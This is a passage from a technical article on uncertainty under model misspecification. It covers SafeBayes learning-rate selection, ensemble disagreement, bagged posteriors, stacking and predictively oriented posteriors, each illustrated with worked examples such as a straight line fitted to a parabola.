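The second term penalizes disagreement between parameter values. Choosing η by the first term alone fails in the in-lier experiment. Hypercompression makes the averaged forecast look excellent, so the chosen η is close to 1 and the predictions of the mean stay poor. Empirical Bayes, which tunes a parameter to make the data as probable as possible, fails for the same reason, and so does leave-one-out cross-validation with log-loss. Leave-one-out cross-validation with squared error works well.

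Grünwald and van Ommen also prove that a Bayesian who trusts the model should expect the gap to vanish quickly. For a countable set of distributions with bounded density ratios, and under a condition on the prior, the expected gap after n observations is, with high probability, at most a constant times (log n)/n. A large total gap therefore suggests misspecification. In-lier regression does not meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem only illustrates the idea in that case.

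The total gap can reveal a problem that is not visible in a single posterior. With the two wrong coins, the posterior usually puts almost all its probability on one coin, but the total gap grows each time the numbers of heads and tails become equal, which happens about √n times in n tosses. Grünwald and van Ommen therefore expect the total to grow as √n, much faster than it would for a correct model.

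The line fitted to the parabola gives hardly any such signal. The gap detects a posterior that fails to concentrate, but here the posterior concentrates quickly on the wrong function. With the noise variance fixed at 0.099, the expected total gap grows as about 1.26 ln n nats, compared with ln n if the data came from a straight line.

### Two versions of the score

Grünwald and van Ommen call the algorithm above R-SafeBayes, where R stands for "randomized". A second version, I-SafeBayes (for "in-model"), uses the posterior mean of the parameters instead of a random draw. Its score is −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, E[θ]), which in linear regression is never higher than the randomized score.

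The difference is easiest to see when the noise variance s² is known. If m is the mean prediction for observation i and v is the posterior variance of that prediction, then

R-score = ½ ln(2πs²) + (yᵢ − m)²/(2s²) + v/(2s²)

The I-score omits the last term, so the in-model version chooses the η with the smallest total squared prediction error. This is close to the cross-validation that statisticians use for regularized regression. The extra term in the R-score always decreases as η increases. Setting s² far too high can make this term dominate and push η up. In one small-sample experiment where this happened, R-SafeBayes did worse than ordinary Bayes.

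When the model also had to learn the noise variance, the in-model version usually had a slightly lower squared error but overestimated its errors, while the randomized version estimated its own errors more accurately. Wu and Martin found that the randomized version did better in their own comparison.

In both versions, the chosen learning rate η depends on the order of the data, even if that order is meaningless. Both also require computing a posterior for each combination of observation and η, or 2,500 posteriors for 100 observations and 25 values of η.

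### Tests beyond the original experiment

A prior favouring few large coefficients can still overfit without SafeBayes. De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, tested two popular priors of this kind, the Bayesian lasso and the horseshoe, using sine and cosine functions of a single input, a correct mean of zero, and half of the points at (0, 0). Both priors overfitted, and their test error at first grew with the sample size. SafeBayes avoided this problem. In an example with 50 observations, η = 0.25 gave a forecast variance almost the same at every input, as it is for each single regression in the model. With η = 1, the variance was small near the data points and large between them.

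Logistic regression failed in a similar way when de Heide and colleagues added easy points to data with 25 irrelevant inputs. A learning rate η of 0.125 gave a much lower log-loss than ordinary Bayes. They set that value by hand, so the result supports tempering but not the algorithm that chooses η.

The gains on real data were smaller. De Heide and colleagues predicted daily maximum temperatures in Seattle and nitrogen dioxide levels in London from the date and time.

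| Method | Seattle, mean squared error (°C²) | London, mean squared error (ppm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe | 6.53 | 1169 |
| Bayesian lasso | 6.16 | 1201 |
| SafeBayes lasso | 6.04 | 1142 |

SafeBayes chose an η below 1 for both data sets and had the lowest error of the three methods, but only by about 2%. Grünwald and van Ommen mention a 2013 master's thesis in which ordinary Bayes somewhat outperformed a related method on most real data sets. They consider this an imperfect test, because the method mixed two versions of SafeBayes and also did poorly on their own in-lier data. It is unclear how often bad misspecification goes unnoticed in practice.

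### How small the learning rate must be

The theory behind SafeBayes uses a critical learning rate, the largest η up to 1 for which every θ in the model satisfies

E[(p(y | x, θ) / p(y | x, θ*))^η] ≤ 1

The average is over the true distribution, and θ* is the pseudo-true parameter. If the model is correct, the condition holds at η = 1 because the true density cancels the denominator. It also holds at η = 1 if the model is convex.

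For a Gaussian model with an assumed variance of 1 and an actual variance of 2, de Heide and colleagues' result gives a critical rate of 1/2, the same rate that corrected the coverage of the posterior interval in the earlier example. For XOR, the regressions that are right about three combinations give the correct label nearly twice the probability that θ* does in those three cases, and almost no probability in the fourth. The average is then close to ¾ × 2^η, so the condition fails for any η above 0.415. The ordinary posterior still concentrates in the XOR example, so the condition is sufficient for good behaviour but not necessary.

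Wu and Martin describe Grünwald and van Ommen's interpretation of the condition, which defines a new model by multiplying the true density by the ratio above, raised to the power η. If η is small enough, ordinary Bayes in the new model gives exactly the tempered posterior of the old one. The new model contains the true density because the ratio is 1 at θ = θ*. Nobody can write this model down without knowing the true distribution, but it explains why tempering can restore concentration. The forecasts still come from the old model, so they keep its error.

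Grünwald (2012) proved that SafeBayes predicts almost as well as if the critical learning rate were known. Its convergence rate is within a constant factor of the rate achieved by drawing parameters from the posterior with the learning rate set to a quarter of the critical value. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, that the ratio between the probabilities any two parameter values give the same outcome is bounded, and that the prior gives enough weight to distributions near the best one.

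The limit on the ratios determines how small a learning rate the grid has to include. If V is twice the largest ratio, the grid must go down to about 1/(2√n ln V). With 10,000 observations and a largest ratio of 50, halving the rate ten times, from 1 to 1/1,024, is enough.

Gaussian regression violates the boundedness condition, because an outcome far from one line's prediction can be arbitrarily more probable under another line. The guarantee is also for the average of the n posteriors computed after each observation, not for the final posterior. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that this averaging is necessary for the proof but not for the method to work. In their experiments, averaging improved ordinary Bayes but didn't make it competitive, and it made little difference to SafeBayes.

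De Heide and colleagues extended part of the theory to generalized linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. They proved that a positive critical learning rate exists if the outcome has exponentially small tails, the predicted means stay within a bounded range, and the model contains the true conditional mean. Below that rate, the posterior concentrates about as fast as in a correct model. The line fitted to the parabola and the logistic regression fitted to XOR both fail the last requirement. De Heide and colleagues suspect that a positive critical rate often exists without this requirement, but they leave the question open.

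### Learning rates that depend on the data

Most theorems about tempered posteriors treat η as a fixed number, but SafeBayes and similar methods compute it from the data. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, allow η to depend on the data in any way and to shrink as the sample grows. They prove that if η goes to zero more slowly than 1/n, the posterior still approaches a normal distribution around the maximum-likelihood estimate, under regularity conditions that do not require a correct model. In general, this convergence fails if η shrinks as fast as 1/n.

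For the posterior mean to have the same large-sample distribution as the maximum-likelihood estimate, η must shrink more slowly than 1/√n, a stricter condition than concentration requires. If η shrinks faster than 1/√n, the prior shifts the mean by more than the sampling error, even when the posterior still concentrates.

Ray and colleagues also simulated several ways of choosing η. The outcome depended on three independent inputs, and the misspecified model omitted the most important one. It also fixed the noise variance at 1, although omitting that input raised the actual variance around the best prediction to 2. In samples of up to 5,000 observations, SafeBayes chose an η that appeared to approach a positive constant. Cross-validation using the log-loss of the averaged forecast chose an η that shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n.

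### What SafeBayes repairs

In the in-lier experiment, SafeBayes restores the behaviour described in premise 1, so the posterior concentrates on the best single distribution in the model and the epistemic estimate goes to zero as the sample grows. SafeBayes fixes the failure to find that distribution, but the model's assumption about the noise is still false.

SafeBayes changes nothing for the line fitted to the parabola. Suppose the noise variance is known and the prior is flat. The least-squares line is the same for every η, so only the last term of the R-score depends on η. After i observations this term averages 1/(ηi) nats, so it is smallest at the largest η on the grid. R-SafeBayes therefore chooses η = 1, which is ordinary Bayes. The I-score is the same for every η, so the tie-breaking rule also selects η = 1.

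SafeBayes can't help with the two wrong coins either. Both biases have the same expected loss, so every weighting of them has the same expected R-score, including the even weighting that would give the correct forecast.

The cross-validation in Ray and colleagues' simulation has the opposite effect. With η close to a constant divided by n, the posterior never concentrates. The remaining disagreement about the coefficients widens the averaged forecast, which partly makes up for the model's noise variance being too low. The epistemic estimate thus stays positive because the model is wrong. In the in-lier regression, scoring the averaged forecast also favored disagreement that improved the log-loss, but the resulting mean was badly wrong.

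## What disagreement within an ensemble can reveal

An ensemble combines several models by averaging their predictions. The members may be copies of one network trained from different random starting weights, models fitted to resampled data, draws from a posterior, or models of different kinds. Practitioners often treat disagreement among the members as a warning that the average may be wrong. For numerical predictions, the usual measure of disagreement is the variance of the members' predictions.

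### The ambiguity identity

Let fᵢ be the prediction of member i at some input, f̄ the average prediction and μ the true mean. Writing fᵢ − μ as (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − μ), squaring, and averaging over the members gives

average of (fᵢ − μ)² = average of (fᵢ − f̄)² + (f̄ − μ)²

The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average add up to zero. Rearranging,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance among the members

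Krogh and Vedelsby derived this identity in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994) and called the variance the ensemble's ambiguity. The identity holds for any non-negative weights that sum to one, including posterior weights. The variance of the predicted mean, which serves as the epistemic estimate in regression, is therefore the ambiguity of the posterior.

The variance is the part of the members' error that averaging removes, and it does not include the error that remains, (f̄ − μ)². Adding the same amount b to every member's prediction changes the error of the average but not the variance. Krogh and Vedelsby, who call this variance the ambiguity, conclude that the members' average error must be large when the ambiguity is large, but can also be large when it is small.

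They also used ambiguity to choose training data. Five small networks learned a square wave, and each new example was the input with the largest ambiguity among 800 random candidates. This gave clearly lower error than choosing examples at random. Measuring ambiguity needs no labels, so the search can include as many candidate inputs as desired. The method worked because the networks could represent the square wave fairly well, so more data where they disagreed corrected their errors.

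The identity applies only to squared error and an ordinary average. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extend it to other losses by changing how the members are combined. For log-loss, the combined forecast q̄ is the geometric mean of the members' probabilities qᵢ, rescaled to add up to one. Then

log-loss of q̄ = average log-loss − average of KL(q̄ ‖ qᵢ)

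The last term again does not depend on the label.

### Fitting the same model many times

When every member of an ensemble fits a straight line to the same data from the parabola, the members all agree. Least squares has a single solution, so they reach the same line from any starting point. The same is true of the logistic regression fitted to XOR.

One can make the members differ by giving each a bootstrap sample, which consists of n observations drawn with replacement from the original n. In large samples, the variance of the fitted lines at input x is then about

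(0.099 + 0.449x²)/n

At x = 0 this disagreement equals the ordinary posterior variance of the predicted mean, so it shrinks at the same rate while the error stays at 1/3. It is also not a guide to where the line is wrong, since it is about 2.5 times as large at x = ±0.58, where the line predicts the mean correctly, as at x = 0.

Parameter ensembles for scientific models have the same problem. *ParetoEnsembles.jl* (2026) describes a test with a model of blood clotting. The training data came from a version of the model in which six rate constants differed by 30% from the fixed values in the fitted model. The ensemble varied ten other parameters, which partly compensated for the wrong constants, so its curves stayed close to the training data. But its 95% intervals contained the true curve at only 31–48% of time points.

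Repeated fits of one wrong model can disagree permanently if training has several equally good solutions. The XOR network with one hidden unit has four, each of which misclassifies a different input combination. If random starting weights lead to each solution equally often, the ensemble's average gives the correct label a probability of 2/3 for every combination, so the ensemble classifies all four correctly. The mutual information is 0.23 bits for every combination, and more data will not reduce it. An exact posterior would usually concentrate on one solution, and the disagreement would disappear.

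### The variance that deep ensembles miss

The members of a deep ensemble usually differ only through random choices in training, but a different data set would also have changed their predictions. If D is the training set and γ stands for the random choices, the total variance of a prediction f splits into

Var(f) = E_D[Var(f | D)] + Var_D(E[f | D])

The inner variance and the inner average are taken over γ. A deep ensemble estimates only Var(f | D) for the one data set it has.

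Jiménez and colleagues measured how much this omits. For the problem where they had found that bias inflates the noise estimate, they drew 20 independent data sets and trained ten networks on each from different starting weights. They used these 200 networks as a reference for the total variance and compared it with a ten-member deep ensemble and a bootstrap ensemble.

| Source of the variance | 100 observations | 500 observations |
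|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |

With 100 observations, the deep ensemble captured about a sixth of the total variance in the reference estimate. When Jiménez and colleagues removed the variance caused by different data sets, the reference estimate was much closer to the ensemble's. They conclude that the deep ensemble captures variation from training but misses variation from the data.

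The absence of data variation may not explain the whole gap. Jiménez and colleagues report that training randomness contributed more than the data at almost all inputs in the reference. That is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.007 out of 0.041, unless a few inputs dominate the averages. Different training lengths may account for some of the gap, since the reference networks trained for 500 passes through the data and the ensembles for 50, 250 or 500.

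Resampling did not close the gap, even though each bootstrap member received its own sample, 60% the size of the training set. Jiménez and colleagues point out that a bootstrap sample can contain only observations already in the data. Where the true function oscillates quickly and the data are sparse, no resample can include an oscillation that the original sample missed.

Even the reference variance leaves out error that all the networks share. The average of all 200 networks had a bias of 0.084 with 100 observations and 0.044 with 500. A perfect estimate of the variance would therefore include what the deep ensemble omits, but it would not reveal this bias.

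### Bagged posteriors

In *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors*, Huggins and Miller (2019) combine the bootstrap with Bayes' rule in a method called BayesBag. It draws many bootstrap data sets, computes an ordinary posterior for each, and averages these posteriors. In practice 50 to 100 data sets are enough, and a computer can process them in parallel.

The covariance of the bagged posterior is the average covariance of the individual posteriors plus the covariance of their means. The first part is ordinary Bayesian uncertainty, and the second reflects how much the estimate depends on the sample. With M observations in each bootstrap data set, the large-sample result is

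covariance ≈ (V⁻¹ + V⁻¹JV⁻¹)/M

The second term is the sandwich covariance. Setting M = n makes the intervals wide enough in large samples, whether or not the model is correct. If the model is correct, the variance is twice what it should be, and M = 2n would correct this.

Resampling helps most when independent data sets lead to contradictory posteriors. Huggins and Miller (2023), in *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors*, point out that two valid 95% intervals from independent data must overlap with probability at least 0.95², or about 90%. By their formula, if a Gaussian model assumes a standard deviation of 1 when the true value is 5, the ordinary intervals overlap only about 42% of the time. In their example with six data sets of 100 observations each, five ordinary intervals missed the true mean, while all six bagged intervals contained it.

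The line fitted to the parabola passes this test without bagging. Two research groups with separate data would get overlapping 95% intervals for the slope about 98% of the time, because both would fit nearly the same wrong line. Huggins and Miller note that overlap is necessary but not sufficient, since a method that always reports the same interval would also pass.

Bagging also does not stop the line's posterior from narrowing, because the size of each bootstrap sample, M, grows with the number of observations, n. With M = n, bagging doubles the variance of the predicted mean at x = 0, from 0.099/n to 0.198/n. The true mean is then 7.5 standard deviations from the prediction after 100 observations and 75 after 10,000.

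In the example of the two wrong coins, the model allows only biases of 0.2 and 0.8. After 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails, the ordinary posterior favours 0.8 by about 10⁶⁰ to 1. In a bootstrap sample, the lead of heads over tails averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 100, so tails come out ahead in roughly 16% of samples. The bagged posterior, which averages the posteriors from these samples, therefore gives 0.8 a probability of about 84%, and the mutual information between the bias and the next toss is 0.15 bits instead of nearly zero. If one allowed bias were closer to the truth than the other, almost every bootstrap sample would favour it given enough data, and the disagreement would disappear.

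Huggins and Miller also turn the comparison between the two posteriors into a test of the model. For a single parameter in large samples, their mismatch index is

(sandwich variance − model variance) / (sandwich variance + model variance)

where the model variance is the corresponding entry of V⁻¹. The index is zero if the ordinary posterior has the right width and positive if it is too narrow. For the line, it is 0.20 for the slope and zero for the intercept. The slope's index does not shrink with more data, so it can give a lasting sign of the curve that the posterior's width does not.

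For XOR, however, the index is zero for every weight. The best prediction is one half, so each label differs from it by one half. The model predicts the same standard deviation, which makes V and J equal. The index detects a posterior of the wrong width, but a misspecified model's posterior can have the right width. In simulations, Huggins and Miller found that the index can also flag a badly chosen prior when the likelihood is correct.

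### Averaging over model classes

Members from different model classes can make different systematic errors, so their disagreement need not disappear as each class receives more data. Whether it remains in the forecast depends on how one weights the classes. Bayesian model averaging weights each class by its posterior probability:

p(class k | D) ∝ p(D | class k) p(class k)

The factor p(D | class k) averages the likelihood over the prior for the parameters of class k. With each observation, its logarithm falls by roughly the expected log-loss of the class's best member. If this loss differs between two classes by Δ nats per observation, the odds in favor of the class with the lower loss grow roughly as exp(nΔ) over n observations. This is posterior concentration again, with the class as the parameter, and it happens even if no class is correct.

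In *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, Minka (2002) calls the method "soft model selection". It assumes that exactly one model class generated all the data, and the weights represent temporary uncertainty about which one. In his example, a point belongs to a category if it lies inside at least two of three circles, and the candidate classifiers are the individual circles. An equal vote among the three is always right, but averaging moves all the weight to one circle and becomes less accurate as data accumulate. Minka adds that all the weight would still move to one classifier if the error rates were 20% and 19.99%.

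Stacking chooses the weights by how well the combined forecast predicts. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, choose non-negative weights w_k that add up to one and maximize

Σᵢ log Σ_k w_k p(yᵢ | all data except yᵢ, class k)

Each forecast is made without the observation it predicts, so memorizing the data does not improve a class's score. Stacking takes the logarithm after summing over classes, so it scores the average forecast. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* applies the same idea to all parameter values of one model.

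Yao and colleagues give an example in which every candidate model is wrong. The data come from a Gaussian with mean 3.4 and variance 1, and the eight candidates are Gaussians with the same variance and integer means from 1 to 8. Model averaging converges to the candidate with mean 3, whose KL divergence from the truth is 0.08 nats. This candidate's log-likelihood is on average 0.1 nats per observation higher than that of the candidate with mean 4, so its average lead after 1,000 observations is 100 nats.

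With unlimited data, stacking gives a weight of about 0.62 to the mean of 3 and 0.38 to the mean of 4. The variance between the two means stays at about 0.24, and this lasting disagreement is a sign here that no candidate is correct. The KL divergence falls to about 0.01 nats, but the combined forecast is still not exact, because its total variance is 1.24 and the true variance is 1.

When one class is correct, the disagreement should disappear. Suppose the candidates for the parabola are a straight line and a quadratic curve. In the limit, both methods give the quadratic a weight of 1 and correctly estimate the noise variance as 0.01, because no combination can have a lower expected log-loss than the true distribution. Yao and colleagues tested a similar case with 15 regressions, where each had one more input than the one before and only the largest was correct. In large samples, stacking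 put all its weight on the correct regression.

Model averaging did worse in that experiment, even though it is designed for a list that contains the true model. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the priors. Making a parameter's prior ten times wider can divide the probability of a class by about ten while hardly changing its predictions. Averaging also gives more weight to a model that appears on the list several times, whereas extra copies do not change the best forecast that stacking can form. Stacking works less well in small samples, where the estimated scores are unreliable. Yao and colleagues' approximation of the scores was poor in simulations with fewer than about five observations per parameter.

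### When disagreement between classes is evidence

If each class has enough data to determine its best fit, a large difference between two fits cannot come from sampling error. Two different predictions of the same mean cannot both be right, so at least one class must be wrong at that input. By the ambiguity identity, if the two predictions differ by d, their average squared error is at least d²/4. The difference does not show which class is wrong, and the best class may still be right.

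For the parabola, an ensemble could combine the straight line with a V-shaped model, a + c|x|. The V-shaped model's best fit is |x| − 1/6, which is much closer to the parabola but still wrong. The table shows the results of averaging the two best fits with equal weights.

| Input | True mean | Line | V shape | Variance between the two | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 0.333 | −0.167 | 0.063 | 0.007 |
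| x = ±0.5 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.007 |
| x = ±1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.063 | 0.174 |

The models disagree at x = 0 and x = ±1, which shows that at least one of them is wrong there, and more data will not remove the disagreement. At x = ±0.5, the models agree exactly on a wrong value. The amount of disagreement is also a poor guide to the size of the error, since it is the same at x = 0 and x = ±1 although the squared error of the models' average is 25 times larger at x = ±1.

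Choosing weights by fit would remove even this signal. If each class estimates its own noise variance, the V shape gains about 0.92 nats per observation over the line, so model averaging soon gives the line almost no weight. The disagreement vanishes, and the noise estimate settles at 0.0156, more than 50% above the true value. Stacking the predicted means to minimize squared error also gives the line no weight, because the V-shaped class contains every flat line. Equal weights preserve the disagreement but give a worse forecast than the V shape alone.

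An ensemble's ability to correct errors depends on whether its models make different errors, not on how many models it has. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) proves that a majority vote is wrong only where at least half of the voters share an error. Using many models with different biases does no harm, but linear models with different amounts of regularization can form a wrong majority when the true class boundary is curved. The one-unit networks for XOR can outvote each error because only one in four of them makes it. A thousand copies of the logistic regression would all make the same errors, so voting could not correct them.

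A wrong model can also make networks of the same kind disagree if the error means they are applied to data unlike their training data. *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles* (2025) trains networks on simulated data to infer a simulator's parameters, and treats disagreement between the networks as a sign that the simulator is wrong. This probably works because the networks extrapolate differently when real data are unlike any simulation. A wrong simulator that can still produce data like the real data would not cause this disagreement.

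Yantovski-Barth, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When precision exceeds fidelity*, compared model classes on a real measurement, the mass of the black hole in the galaxy NGC 4697. They inferred the mass from the motion of gas, using five descriptions of how the galaxy's stars are distributed, two from images and three from the gas motion alone. Bayesian evidence strongly favoured different models for observations at different resolutions, so they weighted the models equally within each group. The spread between models was 2 to 20 times the average uncertainty within a single model, and noise explained little of it.

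All five models also assumed that the brightness of the gas falls off exponentially from the centre. Yantovski-Barth and colleagues tested this by fitting a flexible brightness profile and estimating how far each model's mass would shift. In the low-resolution data, the assumption had raised the mass by 22% to 66% in the three models based on gas motion alone. Because the size of the shift varied between models, part of the shared error appeared in their spread, but the average upward shift did not. Correcting for the assumption brought each model's masses from different observations into agreement, although the correction to the model with the largest shift may be unreliable.

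The same study shows a risk of stacking when the goal is a physical quantity rather than a forecast. These models compensated for the wrong brightness profile by changing the distribution of stars, which improved the fit but biased the black hole's mass. Weighting by predictive score would have favored the better fit despite that bias.

Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, measured how much error six language models from four families share when they stand in for survey respondents. The test used 60 questions in 12 countries for which human answers existed. About 58% of the variance in the models' errors was common to all six, so their disagreement did not reflect it. Zerhoudi then used human answers from seven countries to estimate the constant part of the shared error for each question and subtracted it from the models' estimates for the other five countries. The average error fell from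 0.194 to 0.129, but the disagreement between the models did not change.

Disagreement was more useful for checking differences between countries than levels in a single country. If every model overstates support for an option by the same amount in two countries, the error cancels in the difference. Given one invalid and one valid estimate chosen at random, the models disagreed more on the invalid one 87% of the time for differences and 71% of the time for levels. After the fifth of comparisons with the most disagreement went to human researchers, 55% of the remaining comparisons that the data could settle were still off by more than ten percentage points, down from 64%.

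## Posteriors fitted to make the averaged prediction accurate

SafeBayes penalizes disagreement between the predictions of different parameter values, whereas another group of methods keeps disagreement wherever it improves the averaged forecast. These methods extend stacking from a set of models to all the parameter values of a single model. The posterior can therefore stay spread out when the model is wrong, no matter how much data arrive.

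### Averaging the scores or scoring the average

Let Q be any distribution over parameters. The ordinary posterior is the Q that minimizes

−(1/n) Σ E_Q[log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)] + KL(Q ‖ prior)/n

The predictive methods move the average inside the logarithm:

−(1/n) Σ log E_Q[p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)] + KL(Q ‖ prior)/n

In the ordinary objective, each parameter value contributes its own loss in proportion to its weight, so with enough data all the weight concentrates on the best value. The tempered posteriors that McLatchie and colleagues studied also concentrate on that value. In the predictive objective, the benefit of adding a parameter value depends on which outcomes the rest of Q already predicts well, so a value that is poor on its own can still receive weight if it predicts outcomes that the others predict poorly.

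To see when this leads to a lasting spread, start with all the weight on the pseudo-true parameter θ* and move a small share ε to another value θ. The expected log-loss of the averaged forecast changes by about

ε × (1 − E[p(y | x, θ) / p(y | x, θ*)])

Spreading Q beyond θ* therefore helps if the average ratio exceeds 1 for some θ. If it never does, concentrating Q on θ* is optimal, because the log-loss is convex in Q. The critical learning rate is defined using the same ratio, so a lasting spread is worthwhile exactly when that rate is below 1.

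*Predictive variational inference* (Lai, Linero and Yao, 2024) illustrates this with a Gaussian model whose mean θ is unknown and whose variance is fixed at 1. The data have mean 0 and variance 4, so the average ratio is exp(1.5θ²), which exceeds 1 for every θ other than 0. The ordinary posterior narrows to a point at 0, but the predictive posterior converges to a normal distribution with variance 3, which gives the forecast the correct variance, 1 + 3 = 4. If the data had variance 1/2, the ratio would be exp(−θ²/4), which is never above 1. The forecast would already be too wide and averaging could only widen it, so the predictive posterior would also narrow to a point, even though the model is wrong.

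### Training for diversity

An early version of the idea appears in Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*. It builds on PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit a model's expected loss on new data by its training loss plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. The ordinary posterior minimizes one such bound on the average loss of single parameter values. Masegosa tightens the bound for the averaged forecast by subtracting a measure of diversity:

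log-loss of the average ≤ average log-loss − V, where V = E[Var_Q(p(y | x, θ)) / (2 max p(y | x, θ)²)]

The maximum is over all parameter values. V is zero if every θ gives the observed outcome the same probability.

An ensemble can be trained by minimizing the corresponding bound on the training data. In Masegosa's experiments on two sets of small images, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, all members started from identical weights and saw the same data in the same order, so they would have remained copies of one network without the bound's diversity term. The term made them differ, and the ensemble's test log-loss improved. Versions that fitted a simple normal distribution to the weights gained less, and on CIFAR-10 classification they did no better than a single network.

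Subtracting V does not always prevent collapse, although Masegosa suggests that it does. For XOR, the largest possible probability is 1, so V is half the variance of the predicted probabilities. Any spread in the weights raises the average log-loss at least four times as much as subtracting V lowers the bound. The bound is therefore lowest when all the weights are zero, as in ordinary Bayes.

Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2020), in *PACᵐ-Bayes*, bring the bound closer to the predictive objective. They draw m parameter values from Q and score the average of their forecasts:

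−(1/n) Σ E[log((1/m) Σⱼ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θⱼ))] + KL(Q ‖ prior)/(βn)

With m = 1 and β = 1, this is the ordinary objective. As m grows, the first term approaches the log-loss of the full average. Implementing the objective takes a one-line change to a standard training loss. Their theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the expected log-loss on new data is at most the value of this objective plus a term that does not depend on Q.

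The loss was tested on three regression problems with 10,000 observations each, using a small Bayesian neural network that assumed Gaussian noise of a fixed size. The table gives the KL divergence between the true distribution and the forecast.

| What the model gets wrong | Ordinary objective | Masegosa's tighter bound | Multi-sample bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise is larger than assumed | 46.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
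| Noise varies with the input | 20.33 | 1.16 | 0.03 |
| Outcomes form two groups | 14.21 | 11.57 | 0.15 |

These are large improvements, but in all three problems the network could learn the correct mean and only its assumption about the noise was wrong. Differences between the predictions made with different weights made up for the noise the model left out. The experiment did not include a case like the parabola, where the model cannot represent the true mean.

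When Morningstar and colleagues trained networks to predict the bottom half of an image from the top half, increasing m stopped improving performance, or made it worse, once m approached the number of images in each training step.

### Other scores, and models without noise

Any proper scoring rule can replace the log-loss in the predictive objective. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. Lai and colleagues work out the method for four rules, including one that needs only simulated outcomes and no formula for their probability. They choose Q from a flexible family of distributions. They can also replace the prior in the penalty with the ordinary posterior, in which case a heavy penalty brings the result back to ordinary Bayes.

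*Prediction-Centric Uncertainty Quantification via MMD* (Shen, Knoblauch and colleagues, 2024) applies the predictive objective to deterministic models such as the differential equations of cell biology. As data accumulate, an ordinary posterior over the parameters of such a model narrows until its forecasts are certain but wrong. In the paper's study of cell signalling, this led to overconfidence about a drug's effect. Fitting a flexible statistical model instead would give up the causal mechanism, which scientists need to predict a new drug's effects.

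Shen and colleagues score forecasts by the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two outcomes are, it is

E[k(Y, Y′)] + E[k(D, D′)] − 2E[k(Y, D)]

where Y and Y′ are independent draws from the forecast and D and D′ from the data. Outliers have little influence on it, because they resemble none of the forecasts. It is also easier to estimate than the log-loss, since a few random draws give an unbiased estimate of an average but not of its logarithm. The penalty for leaving the prior is still necessary. Without it, Q would shrink to a handful of isolated parameter values, each explaining one data point well.

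### The PrO posterior and its guarantees

*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* gives the general theory. Its PrO posterior minimizes

λₙ × (average score of the averaged forecast) + KL(Q ‖ prior)

over all distributions Q, with any proper score for which lower is better. Here λₙ corresponds to the effective sample size ηn of a tempered posterior. Setting λₙ = n with log-loss gives the predictive objective above, but the main theorem uses a smaller rate, about √n up to logarithmic factors.

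How much the method can achieve depends on how the model is wrong. Misspecification is non-trivial if some average of the model's forecasts scores better than the best single parameter value, and trivial otherwise. The Gaussian model with too large a variance is trivially misspecified. Grünwald and van Ommen's "bad misspecification" is related to non-trivial misspecification but narrower. In the most favourable case, called convex recovery, some average reproduces the true distribution exactly, as in Lai and colleagues' example with variance 4.

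The main theorem, which holds for large enough samples, compares the expected error of the PrO posterior with that of a generalized posterior built from the same score. Error here is the divergence that the score implies, which is KL divergence for log-loss.

| Situation | Expected error of the PrO forecast |
|---|---|
| Correct model | Exceeds that of the generalized posterior by at most order νₙ |
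| Non-trivial misspecification | Strictly below that of the generalized posterior, and within order νₙ of the best average |
| Convex recovery | At most order νₙ, so it goes to zero |

For many scores, νₙ is log(n)/√n. The theorem assumes independent observations, a convex score, and a prior with enough mass near the best parameter value or values. It also assumes that average scores on the sample approach their expected values fast enough. Log-loss can be infinite, so it needs extra restrictions to reach the same rate.

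When the model is correct, fitting the posterior this way slows learning. With λₙ near √n, the posterior in theory narrows as n^(−1/4), like a tempered posterior with η = 1/√n, so making it ten times narrower takes 10,000 times as much data. The paper attributes this to the choice of λₙ. Lai and colleagues also found slower narrowing in their simulations.

One experiment in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* is a linear regression with two inputs and 500 observations. The model assumes fixed coefficients, but the second coefficient is randomly +2 or −2 for each observation. Least squares would estimate it near the average, zero, which is wrong for every observation. An even mixture of two regressions reproduces the data exactly, so convex recovery holds. The PrO posterior forecast 1,000 new observations better than the generalized posterior on three scores. It still did better with added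 heavy-tailed noise, which makes exact recovery impossible.

The PrO posterior lacks the step-by-step updating that Bissiri and colleagues insisted on. How useful a parameter is depends on how well the others explain the whole data set, so each new observation requires refitting to all the data.

### What the computation costs

The PrO posterior has no explicit formula, even for simple models. The paper approximates it with a set of parameter values, called particles, that are updated together. With log-loss, each observation pulls a particle in the direction that would make that observation more probable. This pull is divided by the observation's average probability under the other particles. Observations that already have high probability under the other particles therefore pull less, so the particles tend to spread out and fit different parts of the data. A further term pulls the particles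 towards the prior, and random noise keeps them from collapsing onto isolated points.

Every step requires computing the likelihood of the data under every particle. A regression with only 21 parameters, used to predict the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, took 256 particles and 4,000 steps. Users also have to choose the number of particles and the step size. The paper describes straightforward implementations as infeasible for high-dimensional problems, which would include large neural networks. The approximations by Masegosa, Morningstar and Lai need less computation, but the theorem does not cover them because they restrict Q to a chosen family or replace the score with a bound.

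### Mixtures of lines on the parabola

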